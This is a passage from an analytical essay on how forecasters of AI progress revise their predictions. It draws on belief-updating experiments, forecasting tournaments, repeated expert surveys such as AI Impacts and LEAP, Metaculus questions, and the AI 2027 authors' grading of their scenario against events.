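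The second study is more convincing. Massey and Wu chose sequences for which the correct final answer was nearly the same in every setting, at about 40%, 50% or 60%, so the 32 subjects should have given similar answers in all of them. But their answers tended to be too high in stable, noisy settings and too low in unstable, precise ones. Of the 32 subjects, 29 leaned in the predicted direction.

In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each correct prediction. They should have switched to blue once the blue urn was more likely than the red one. On average, they switched when the chance that the urn had changed was only 11% in the most stable and noisy setting, but waited until it was 90% in the most unstable and precise one. According to Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023), earlier research on probability judgements in such environments supports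 the same pattern.

The kind of answer people give also seems to affect how well they revise it. Subjects in the first study, who could adjust a probability by any amount, underreacted overall. Those in the third, who had to name a colour, changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. Massey and Wu suggested that people who give probabilities stay too close to their last answer, while people who must choose between two colours easily react to noise. An AI forecaster who publishes only her most likely year is a bit like the people choosing colours, since she can't move her forecast by a fraction of a year.

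### Weak and strong news

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, offered a simpler explanation for why people sometimes revise too much and sometimes too little. People often know which way a piece of news should move their beliefs but not how far. If they are unsure of its strength, they treat it as medium-strength, so they overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news.

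Earlier experiments had mostly used strong signals, which may be why conservatism looked universal. Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people a single card from one of two decks, one with more spades and one with more diamonds, and asked how likely it was to have come from each deck. The researchers varied the strength of the signal by changing how different the decks were. People's answers were too low when the correct answer was 67% or more and too high when it was below 60%. They treated the very weakest signals as if they were twice as strong.

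A 2023 draft of the same paper, by Augenblick and colleagues, summarised the results with a formula. If *S* is the true strength of a signal, measured as the change it should make to the logarithm of the odds, people on average treat it as

$$\hat S = 0.88\,S^{0.76}$$

Under this formula, a card that should move someone from 50% to 55% moves them to 56.5%, and a card that should move them to 90% moves them only to 83%. The predicted revision is correct when the card should move them to about 64%.

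Cards are artificial, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as an imaginary game went on. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth, which can be decisive. The change from overreaction to underreaction came in the third quarter.

The researchers found the same pattern when people had money at stake, in bets on about 260,000 sporting events and in roughly 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. They used Augenblick and Rabin's result that a rational forecaster's movement should, on average, equal her fall in uncertainty. When an option was months from expiry, the probabilities implied by its price moved back and forth a lot, while uncertainty hardly fell. In the last two weeks before expiry, the movement was no more than the fall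 in uncertainty, and sometimes less. Prices also reflect investors' attitudes to risk, so they are less direct evidence about beliefs than the card experiment.

### Which condition does AI progress resemble?

AI progress falls between Massey and Wu's two extreme cases. It seems unstable, since new training methods can change its speed, and individual measurements are noisy, as METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 shows. Instability should push forecasters toward underreaction and noise toward overreaction, and the experiments give no reason to expect either effect to be stronger. AI forecasters also have less information than the students did, because nobody tells them how likely the trend is to change or how noisy a benchmark is.

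The work on weak and strong news is more useful here, because the strength of a piece of news depends on the question. A model's score this November is strong evidence about whether some model will pass a slightly higher score by December, but weak evidence about whether Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive by 2040. The same forecaster might therefore underreact to the score when forecasting the benchmark and overreact to it when forecasting TED-AI.

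Surveys of economic forecasters fit this. In *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, Bastianello and Imas (2025) reported that these surveys mostly show overreaction, with more overreaction at long horizons and more underreaction at short ones. They also noted more underreaction for persistent series, in which a change tends to last. AI capability is persistent, since the field rarely loses an ability once it has it. A forecast for TED-AI has a long horizon, which favours overreaction, but concerns a persistent quantity, which favours underreaction.

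Whether news arrives in pieces or all at once could also affect how much people revise their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and receives ten independent pieces of news, each of which should take her from 50% to 55% on its own. Together they should take her to 88%. If she applies the fitted formula to each piece in turn, she ends up at 93%. If she gets all ten in one report and applies the formula to their combined strength, she reaches only 82%. Someone who updates on every model release could therefore overreact, while someone who reads one review a year could underreact to the same facts. These estimates extrapolate from responses to single cards. When the researchers showed people several signals at once, people paid too little attention to how many there were.

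The pattern also depends on people knowing whether news should raise or lower their estimate. Augenblick and colleagues expected general underreaction when the direction is ambiguous, because people then stay close to what they already believed. The direction of AI news is often ambiguous. If a model scores well on coding tasks but its developers find it unhelpful, it is unclear whether a forecaster should predict an earlier or later date for the Automated Coder. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, a working paper, attributes the usual pattern to people neglecting one feature of a signal, and notes that the pattern may not hold when they neglect several.

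### Geopolitical forecasting tournaments

Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community's research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world politics. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and scored their forecasts. Its most accurate forecasters were the first people to be called "superforecasters".

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 of the volunteers, who worked alone on 481 questions such as whether a head of state would leave office by a certain date. Half of the questions lasted less than 81 days. The average person made two forecasts per question, and the average revision was 20 percentage points. The superforecasters, whom the researchers analysed separately, made about five forecasts per question, and their average revision was 11 points.

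To avoid judging updating habits and accuracy on the same questions, the researchers measured people's habits on one random half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half. They then divided people at the median revision size (19 points) and the median number of forecasts per question (1.6):

| How people revised | Number of people | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent revisions | 164 | 0.292 |
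| Large, frequent revisions | 93 | 0.374 |
| Small, infrequent revisions | 94 | 0.394 |
| Large, infrequent revisions | 164 | 0.432 |

These scores use an older version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so a forecaster who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The gap between the best and worst groups is large on this scale.

Atanasov and colleagues warned against concluding that forecasters should make small revisions. People who made small revisions had better forecasts from the start, and so had less to correct. Much of their advantage had gone by their last forecast on a question. People who revised often were no better than others at the start, but their last forecasts were much better. Revising often seems to have helped in a way that revising by small amounts did not, although frequent revisers also read more news and knew more about politics.

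The researchers then recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each revision had been smaller or larger. Cutting all revisions by 30% made the final forecasts up to 4% less accurate. Making them 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by only 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones, so forecasters had a slight tendency to underreact.

Yet by Augenblick and Rabin's test, the forecasts moved too much on average, and only the people who made small revisions had about the right amount of movement. Both results can be true because the recalculation scored only the last forecast, while the movement test counts every change along the way. For example, a forecaster who goes from 40% to 70%, back to 45%, and finally to 75% on something she should consider 85% likely has moved too much and still ended up too low.

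The tournament also included an experiment in which the organisers randomly gave about half of the participants an hour of training, which made them 8% to 10% more accurate. Trained participants also made revisions that were 12% smaller, and a statistical analysis attributed 29% of the gain in accuracy to this. But the organisers trained people to start from historical frequencies and combine several sources, not to revise by less. Those methods may have improved their first forecasts so that they needed smaller revisions. The random assignment shows that the training worked, but it can't separate the effect of smaller revisions from the effect of better first forecasts.

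Atanasov and colleagues doubted that their results would carry over to fields where large shifts are common, such as clinical trials, in which a few results decide almost everything. AI may be another such field. If a new training method doubles the speed of progress, a forecaster who has learned to distrust large revisions will be slow to respond.

### Debates about AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast the chance of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. They gave forecasts alone and then in teams, and the organisers rewarded good explanations as well as good forecasts. Because some questions would not be settled until 2100, part of the reward depended on predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

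The two groups disagreed most about AI. At the end, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Although the participants had exchanged millions of words, neither group had changed the other's forecasts much.

One possible reason was that people hadn't engaged deeply enough with the other side. In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen for their strong disagreement about AI. Eleven were sceptical of the risk (nine superforecasters and two AI specialists) and eleven were concerned about it. The institute had them spend weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. Their median probabilities of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were:

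| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log odds, the scale Bayes' rule uses. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, so part of their disagreement was about speed.

The medians don't show whether these people revised less than they should have, because a debate, unlike drawing chips from a bag, may not provide new evidence. Many participants had probably already heard the main arguments and taken them into account, in which case hearing them again shouldn't have changed their forecasts. They also knew from the start that intelligent people disagreed with them. On the other hand, at least one group must be badly wrong about the strength of the evidence, and weeks of discussion did little to convince either group that it was mistaken. The institute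 also chose people for their extreme views, so they may have been harder to persuade than most AI forecasters.

These debates tested whether arguments change people's minds, whereas a forecaster whose benchmark prediction has just failed has learned a new fact.

### Saying in advance how one would revise

Researchers can ask forecasters in advance how new facts would change their forecasts. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event assuming that something else happens first, such as AI mastering a certain benchmark. A forecaster who publishes one shows how she expects to revise, and anyone can later compare this with how she actually revises.

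Conditional forecasts also help show why two people disagree. They might expect different events, or they might expect the same events but disagree about what those events would mean. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. So their original estimate was low partly because they doubted that AGI would arrive by then.

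METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used the method in a pilot with 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress would become three times faster before 2029. They measured progress by effective compute, which counts better algorithms as though they were additional computing power. The answer would be yes if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

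| Assumption | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The two groups almost agreed on the assumption about month-long projects. By the martingale property, a single forecaster who says 8% now and would say 18% if AI beats the researchers can give at most a 44% chance that AI will beat them. Group medians needn't obey this rule, because the median forecaster may be a different person on each question.

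The forecasters also considered what they would think if AI outperformed people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day. This hardly changed their answers, which was right because many of them already expected it to happen by 2027.

The groups remained far apart on what faster progress would do to society. The experts' medians were above 18% for each of four extreme outcomes, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed that progress had become three or ten times faster, but this didn't close the gap. Because there were few participants and their estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, one or two people could have shifted some of these medians a lot.

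A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute came close to a natural test of whether people revise their forecasts as they said they would. Biosecurity experts estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030. When researchers ran the troubleshooting test, they found that an existing OpenAI model already had.

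The experts should then, by their own answers, have moved to roughly 1.5%. An expert who moved only to 0.6% would have revised her forecast by a quarter as much as she had said she would. She should also have asked whether she was underestimating AI in other areas, since she had been wrong by at least five years in this one.

No published follow-up seems to have asked the same experts for a new estimate, and no other study seems to have checked whether AI forecasters later revised their forecasts as they had said they would. Such a check would need care, because other conditions also change before an assumed event happens. By the time an AI system matches the virologists, its developer may have added safeguards, and a forecaster could reasonably stay below the figure she gave earlier. Researchers would have to ask soon after the event and find out what else had changed her mind.

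### From short questions to distant dates

The laboratory results do apply to AI forecasters in one respect. They show that underreaction isn't a fixed trait, so how a forecaster revises her answers to short-term questions is a poor guide to how she revises her answers to distant ones. A forecaster who is slow to raise her benchmark forecasts may not be slow to move her date for TED-AI, and the research on weak signals suggests she could be moving that date too much.

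The tournament results are harder to apply, because small revisions are a good sign only when the starting forecast was good. On a three-month question, the outcome soon shows whether it was. But we can't yet tell whether someone who barely revises a forecast about 2045 was right from the start or is stubborn.

AI forecasters may also have different motives from the people in these experiments. Atanasov and colleagues noted that a mostly American group of volunteers had little emotional stake in questions on topics such as Zimbabwe's leadership. People who forecast AI often work in the field or have argued publicly for a particular date. Massey and Wu suspected that people with a stake in things staying as they were would be slower to notice a change, but they did not test this in their experiments.

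## Repeated surveys of experts and forecasters

Surveys give the longest record of how AI forecasts change. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) identify 19 surveys that asked when human-level AI would arrive, the oldest from 1972. They believed they were the first to put such questions to the same people twice. The other surveys were cross-sectional, with a new sample each time, so they can show that the average view in a profession has moved but not whether any particular person revised their forecast.

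### How a median can move when nobody changes their mind

The median forecast can change between surveys of different people even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose some researchers expect human-level AI in 2040 and the rest expect it in 2070. If 55 of the 100 researchers in one survey say 2070, the median is 2070. If 55 of a different 100 say 2040 a year later, the median falls by thirty years to 2040. The median can also stay the same when many people revise their forecasts, if the revisions cancel out.

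Real samples contain groups with very different views. Zhang and colleagues found that AI researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI in about half the time that researchers with North American degrees did. People who studied in Asia were also only 84% as likely as the average invitee to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, according to its *FAQ* on these surveys. If more of them answered the next survey, the median date would move earlier even without any news about AI.

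The form of the question matters even more. A survey can ask for a year ("In how many years will there be a 50% chance?") or for a probability ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). A coherent forecaster's answers would imply the same distribution either way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey that randomly gave each researcher one of the two forms. Those who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than any change in the date for human-level AI between two successive surveys in the series. Surveys can still be compared over time if half the sample gets each form every time, but a survey that used only one form can't be reliably compared with a survey that used only the other.

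The method used to combine thousands of answers into one date also affects the result. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of the curves' parameters, because they had evidence that this gives more accurate forecasts. For the same 2016 answers, the first method gives 2061 and the second gives 2058.

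For other questions, the choice of summary makes a difference of more than three years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original paper on the 2016 survey, gives a median answer of 100 years, or 2116, for the automation of all human occupations. The averaged curves for 2016 give 2136. The averaged curves for 2023 give 2116, which is twenty years earlier. Someone who compared that date with the median answer from 2016 would wrongly conclude that the forecast had not changed in seven years.

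Finally, people tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump when only a few answers change. AI Impacts also asks researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the next survey, which may overstate how much opinion changed. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the newer survey, reports that 51% of respondents gave at least 10% when the three versions of the question are combined. The median would have stayed below 10% if a few respondents in every hundred had given lower answers. In 2023, the share giving at least 10% was already between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording.

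### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run its survey four times with almost identical questions, which avoids many of these problems. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked when this will be feasible, whether or not anyone actually replaces the workers.

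A random part of the sample gets a different question, about when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. These are the dates by which the combined forecasts reach 50%:

| Survey taken | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

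The figures for 2016 to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues. The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' project page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates in the last row come from Portfolio.

AI Impacts published the latest survey results in September 2026, more than 18 months after the researchers answered. Their answers therefore don't reflect the events of 2026, and they predate by more than a year Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose time horizon METR put at about 12 hours.

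From 2016 to 2022 the HLMI date moved by only a year. If a milestone fails to arrive and there is no other news, its median date normally moves later, as the example of the constant hazard showed. A date that barely moves therefore suggests that the researchers had learned some good news about progress, roughly enough to offset that shift.

The occupations date, by contrast, moved 28 years later over the same six years. The two questions went to random parts of the same samples, so a change in who answered the survey can't easily explain why one date moved and the other didn't. Perhaps forecasts more than a century ahead are very noisy. The 2022 results could be used to support either the claim that researchers had become more sceptical or the claim that they hadn't, depending on the question chosen.

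The shift between 2022 and 2023 is much harder to dismiss. The surveys were only about 15 months apart, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT between them. The forecast date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation of occupations. Grace and colleagues tested both shifts among respondents who gave years and found them too large to be plausibly explained by sampling error.

Grace and colleagues invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, then added four more publication venues in 2023, which could also have produced a false shift. But they found that authors from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two. Even the people who named probabilities in 2023, whose dates are always later, put HLMI 34 years away, closer than the 37 years from both forms together in 2022. Many researchers very likely did revise their forecasts,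 though they can't be identified from the survey.

The size of the revision depends on which part of the forecast one looks at. The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. The survey also asked about specific tasks, such as folding laundry and building a payment website. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both years, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average; it moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. A one-year change in the specific tasks seems hard to reconcile with a 13-year change in the general milestone.

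The mismatch looks smaller when the revisions are measured as a proportion of the expected wait. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, or by about 35%. If a task was ten years away in 2022 and its date then moved one year earlier, it would have been 7.75 years away by the next survey, a fall of about 22%. Someone who decides that AI is progressing faster in general should shorten all their expected waits by a similar proportion, which moves distant dates by many more years than near ones. The researchers' revisions roughly fit this pattern.

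Researchers' revisions look worse over a longer period. Of the 18 tasks that they had also forecast in 2016, 15 had later dates by 2023, even though the date for HLMI, the most general milestone, had moved 14 years earlier. These changes can be consistent, because HLMI depends on whichever task comes last. If researchers had been too optimistic about easy tasks and too pessimistic about the hardest one, they should have revised in both directions. But they may also have considered each question separately and never checked whether their answers were consistent. In every survey, the date for automating all occupations has been more than fifty years later than the date for all tasks, which suggests that many of them don't check.

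The most recent revision, from 2047 to 2042, continues in the same direction. Successive revisions in one direction can indicate underreaction, but these are weak evidence of it because they are changes in a group average and the series has only three revisions. The sample also changed. The project sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and 10% responded, compared with 15% in 2023. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since these companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts draws its list from. If their share fell between the two surveys and they expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the true revision was larger than five years.

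A five-year change is also small next to the uncertainty in any of these forecasts. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, recommends dropping the single median year. It combines the questions about tasks and occupations and suggests reporting that experts give full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### Asking the same people again

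In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 researchers who had answered the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 usable sets of answers to the same people's answers from a little over three years earlier. Each person got the same definition of HLMI and form of question as before. Their combined 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076.

The 14-year delay over three years was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that the researchers lost confidence. With 49 people whose answers are often decades apart, a few large changes can move the combined date a long way. The result doesn't establish that their forecasts stayed the same, either. The study was too small to distinguish a 14-year delay from no change, let alone detect the few years' difference that separates a good revision from a poor one.

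The 49 may also differ from the people who didn't reply. Only 14% of those who replied to the second survey had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't, and researchers with Asian degrees tend to give earlier dates. This affects the dates the panel gave, but it would affect how those dates changed only if researchers from different regions also reacted differently to the news.

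Besides the panel, Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample of authors, whose combined forecast was that by 2060 machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 2016 respondents had forecast when machines would do *every* task better and more cheaply, and combining their answers by the same method gives 2058. The team took the similar dates as a sign of stable opinion, but a coherent group should have given the easier milestone an earlier date, not a slightly later one. One explanation is that opinion had become more pessimistic and the easier definition hid this, which would fit the panel's later date. The other is that respondents pay little attention to definitions and answer a vaguer question about when AI will match people.

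AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out that the 2019 team reworded many of its other questions. The 2022 survey went back to the original wording, so it is a better comparison with the 2016 survey.

The 2019 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, while the comparable date from 2016 was 2059. Zhang and colleagues thought this might reflect the arrival of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The respondents seem to have noticed rapid progress in language and moved this date 25 years earlier, without moving their date for human-level AI. That could be reasonable if they thought robotics or scientific research would take longest. Looking back from 2026, they could also have seen important evidence and applied it too narrowly.

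### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the debates about AI risk, now surveys a much larger standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the first wave, in mid-2025, the institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. It repeated the question between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports how the answers changed.

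Panelists answered on a ten-point scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Electricity, a technology of the century, is at level 8, and agriculture, a technology of the millennium, is at level 9. Level 10 is for events comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist spread her probability over the levels, which gives an expected level for each person. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, and among the public, the averages were:

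| Group | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast. Another 15% raised their forecast by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

The superforecasters' average change of 0.39 was a substantial revision, although three-quarters of the panel hardly moved and AI improved a great deal in those nine months. One point on this scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity. To raise her expected level by one, a panelist would have to move all her probability up one level. A change of 0.39 is equivalent to moving 39 percentage points of probability up one level.

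The right comparison is with how much a rational panelist should have expected to move. Augenblick and Rabin's identity has a version for expected values: on average, the squared size of the revisions equals the fall in variance. Suppose a panelist's distribution for 2040 has a standard deviation of one point, and that she expects her uncertainty to shrink at an even rate over the fifteen years. Nine months is 5% of that time, so her revision should have a typical size of

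$$\sqrt{0.05\times 1^2}\approx 0.22\text{ points}$$

By this standard, the experts' average rise of 0.20 is an ordinary response to nine months of moderately good news about AI progress, and the superforecasters' rise of 0.39 is rather large. Nearly every rational panelist would stay within one point, so the 74% figure is not evidence of stubbornness.

Surprisingly, the other 26% of the panel moved by more than a point. That makes the average squared revision at least 0.26, more than five times the expected figure calculated earlier. Even if the typical panelist's standard deviation was 1.5 points, the expected figure would be only 0.11. If those nine months were exceptionally informative about 2040, most of the large revisions should have gone in the same direction, but they split 15 to 11.

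Some panelists may have seen different news or read the same news differently. A simpler explanation is that many people can't reproduce a forecast they gave nine months earlier. Someone who divides her probability among ten levels in a few minutes might give a noticeably different answer the next day. The institute could measure this variation by asking some panelists the question twice in one week, when hardly any news has arrived, and subtract it from the nine-month changes. Until then, we can't say how many of the individual changes were revisions rather than random variation. The average rise is more reliable, because random variation of this size would move the average of 264 people by only about 0.05 points.

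Averages can't show whether a revision of 0.20 was enough, because that depends on what the experts had expected. An expert who had already predicted the progress of those nine months had no reason to revise. Progress may still have been faster than the panel expected after its revision. Experts and superforecasters predicted that the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about three and a half hours, but METR reported one of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. That doesn't mean they were also too slow to revise their forecasts for 2040.

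The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which cut the gap between the groups from 0.36 points to 0.17. In mid-2025, the level that superforecasters most often considered likeliest was a technology of the decade. By the following spring it was a technology of the century, which had been the experts' view throughout. The superforecasters may have learned from events that the experts were closer to the truth, and they may also have learned directly from the experts, since the institute publishes both groups' results.

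The experts still disagree very widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, a quarter of the panel's experts in 2025 gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30% or less. These experts can't all have been well calibrated, and a 0.20 rise in the average doesn't show whether the mistaken ones revised their forecasts.

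In the 2026 wave, the institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

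LEAP's 2050 and AI Impacts' 2042 are not directly comparable, so the gap between them does not show that experts have lengthened their timelines. The LEAP date applies only if AGI arrives this century. For a forecaster who gives that an 80% chance, the unconditional median is the date at which the conditional distribution reaches 62.5%. With the experts' 75% point at 2065, that would be in the late 2050s. The two surveys also define their milestones differently and have different respondents. Repeating the same LEAP question will be far more informative than any comparison with another survey.

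### Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus can revise whenever they like, so its medians reflect news sooner than an annual survey does. Two of its questions, both open since 2020, ask for the date of the first "weakly general AI" and of the "first general AI system". In the first few years, forecasters responded to progress by moving both medians to much earlier dates. In 2025 and 2026 the medians moved later, even though METR's time horizons and other measures of capability kept rising.

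The resolution criteria can account for part of this. As 80,000 Hours noted, Metaculus's definition of AGI includes general robotic skill, and a milestone with several requirements arrives only when AI meets the last of them. Longer time horizons on software tasks are weak evidence of progress in robotics, so a forecaster who saw coding improve quickly and robotics improve slowly could sensibly move her date for the general system later. This explanation works less well for weakly general AI, which doesn't require a robot. If robotics were the whole explanation, the median date for weakly general AI should have stayed the same or moved earlier.

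Both questions require a single system to pass a set of specified tests, which someone has to run. As AI companies lose interest in older tests, forecasters may expect a longer delay between when a system gains the ability and when a test result settles the question. In that case, a later median would reflect an expected delay in testing and would not be a reason to expect slower progress in AI.

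Some of the movement would have happened without any news, because a forecaster's median normally moves later as time passes without the event. The size of that shift depends on her original distribution, so detecting any other revision requires looking at the distribution's shape. When she only rules out the dates that have passed, she divides all her remaining probabilities by the same number. If she used to think 2032 was twice as likely as 2036, she should still think so. A change in that ratio means that she has also revised her view of the future. This test is exact for one person but only approximate for a group, because the people who expected the event soonest have the most probability to redistribute.

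The remaining possibility is turnover among participants. A famous question attracts newcomers whenever AI is in the news, and early enthusiasts may stop updating. One can check for this, as Zhang and colleagues did on a small scale, by looking only at people who forecast both before and after the change and seeing whether their own dates moved. If the median for that fixed group stayed the same while the public median moved by a year or two, the public shift would be due to different people forecasting rather than people revising their forecasts.

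## AI 2027 graded against events

AI 2027 made many predictions about 2025 and 2026, leading up to its more dramatic ones. Its authors have graded these early predictions twice and used the results to work out new dates.

### The scenario

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on April 3, 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants but struggle to get people to use them, while more specialised agents begin to change programming and research. Late that year, OpenBrain trains Agent-1, a model that is especially good at helping with AI research. Coding automation follows in early 2026, and in mid-2026 the Chinese government consolidates its country's AI projects to catch up. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by the spring of 2027, and during that year AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence.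 *AI 2027* calls this last stretch the takeoff. The story then splits into two endings.

AI 2027's authors have said that when they published the scenario, it was faster than their median forecasts, though close to most of their modes. They therefore expected reality to fall somewhat behind it. Progress had reached two-thirds of the scenario's pace, which Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) mistakenly reported as two-thirds of the pace the authors expected.

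### The February 2026 grading

In this method, the forecaster writes down a detailed trajectory, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, she measures their pace against the trajectory and speeds up or slows down the rest of her forecast to match. If events have gone in a different direction altogether, she has no sensible pace to measure.

OpenAI was valued at about $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. The scenario had valuations reaching $500 billion two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months. On that measure alone, progress was about a third as fast as in the scenario.

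AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) applied the method to everything the scenario had predicted for the period up to the end of 2025:

| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| METR's 80% time horizon | A steepening curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on the curve |
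| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October |
| Speed-up of AI software research due to AI | Growth from its early-2025 level | Late-2025 estimate similar to the original early-2025 one |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, but perhaps no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |

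Progress fell short of AI 2027's predictions most clearly on SWE-bench Verified. The best score was 72% when the scenario was written. AI 2027 predicted a gain of 13 points within a few months, but the actual gain was 2.5. Respondents to a survey of predictions for 2025 also overestimated progress on the benchmark, expecting a best score of 88% by December when the actual best was 81%. However, they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue, predicting only about half the actual figure.

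The authors estimated the overall pace by grouping the 15 quantitative predictions into categories and combining the category scores. Depending on the method, progress was between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, which they described as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but it would mainly have measured computing power, which was the subject of seven predictions and was mostly on schedule.

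The authors gave computing power less weight because they were fairly sure how much of it companies would have, but much less sure how capable an AI it would produce. Capability itself can be measured, so they thought those measurements should count for more. This is sensible, and it gave them a worse grade than the direct average would have. But the weighting is still a judgement, and a reader who disagrees with it can change the overall pace by ten or twenty points without disputing any individual result.

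The qualitative predictions did better. The authors thought most of them were on pace, including the prediction that agents would be impressive but unreliable and that few people would use them as personal assistants. One clear error was underestimating how close the race between companies would be. The scenario gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months, while the authors thought the real leader was at most two months ahead.

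### From a pace to a date

The simplest way to turn a pace into a date is to divide the scenario's remaining months by it, counting here from April 2025.

The takeoff in AI 2027 starts in about January 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends 12 months later. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months become 32 and the 33 become 51. The takeoff then runs from December 2027 to June 2029, which matches the range of late 2027 to mid-2029 that AI Futures Project published. Other paces from the same grading give quite different dates:

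| Pace | What it measures | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Time horizon, corrected curve | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| 0.84 | Median of the 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.75 | Mean of the 15 predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | The authors' overall figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.58 | Lowest combined category score | April 2028 | December 2029 |

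The simple division assumes that the forces behind AI progress stay as strong as they were in 2025. The authors expected them to weaken, because AI companies can't keep increasing their computing power and staff as quickly as they have been. To account for this, they first set up their newer forecasting model so that, with no slowdown, it produced a takeoff at the rescaled dates. Adding the slowdown then moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out the possibility that AI could also speed up research on computer chips, which would bring the takeoff forward.

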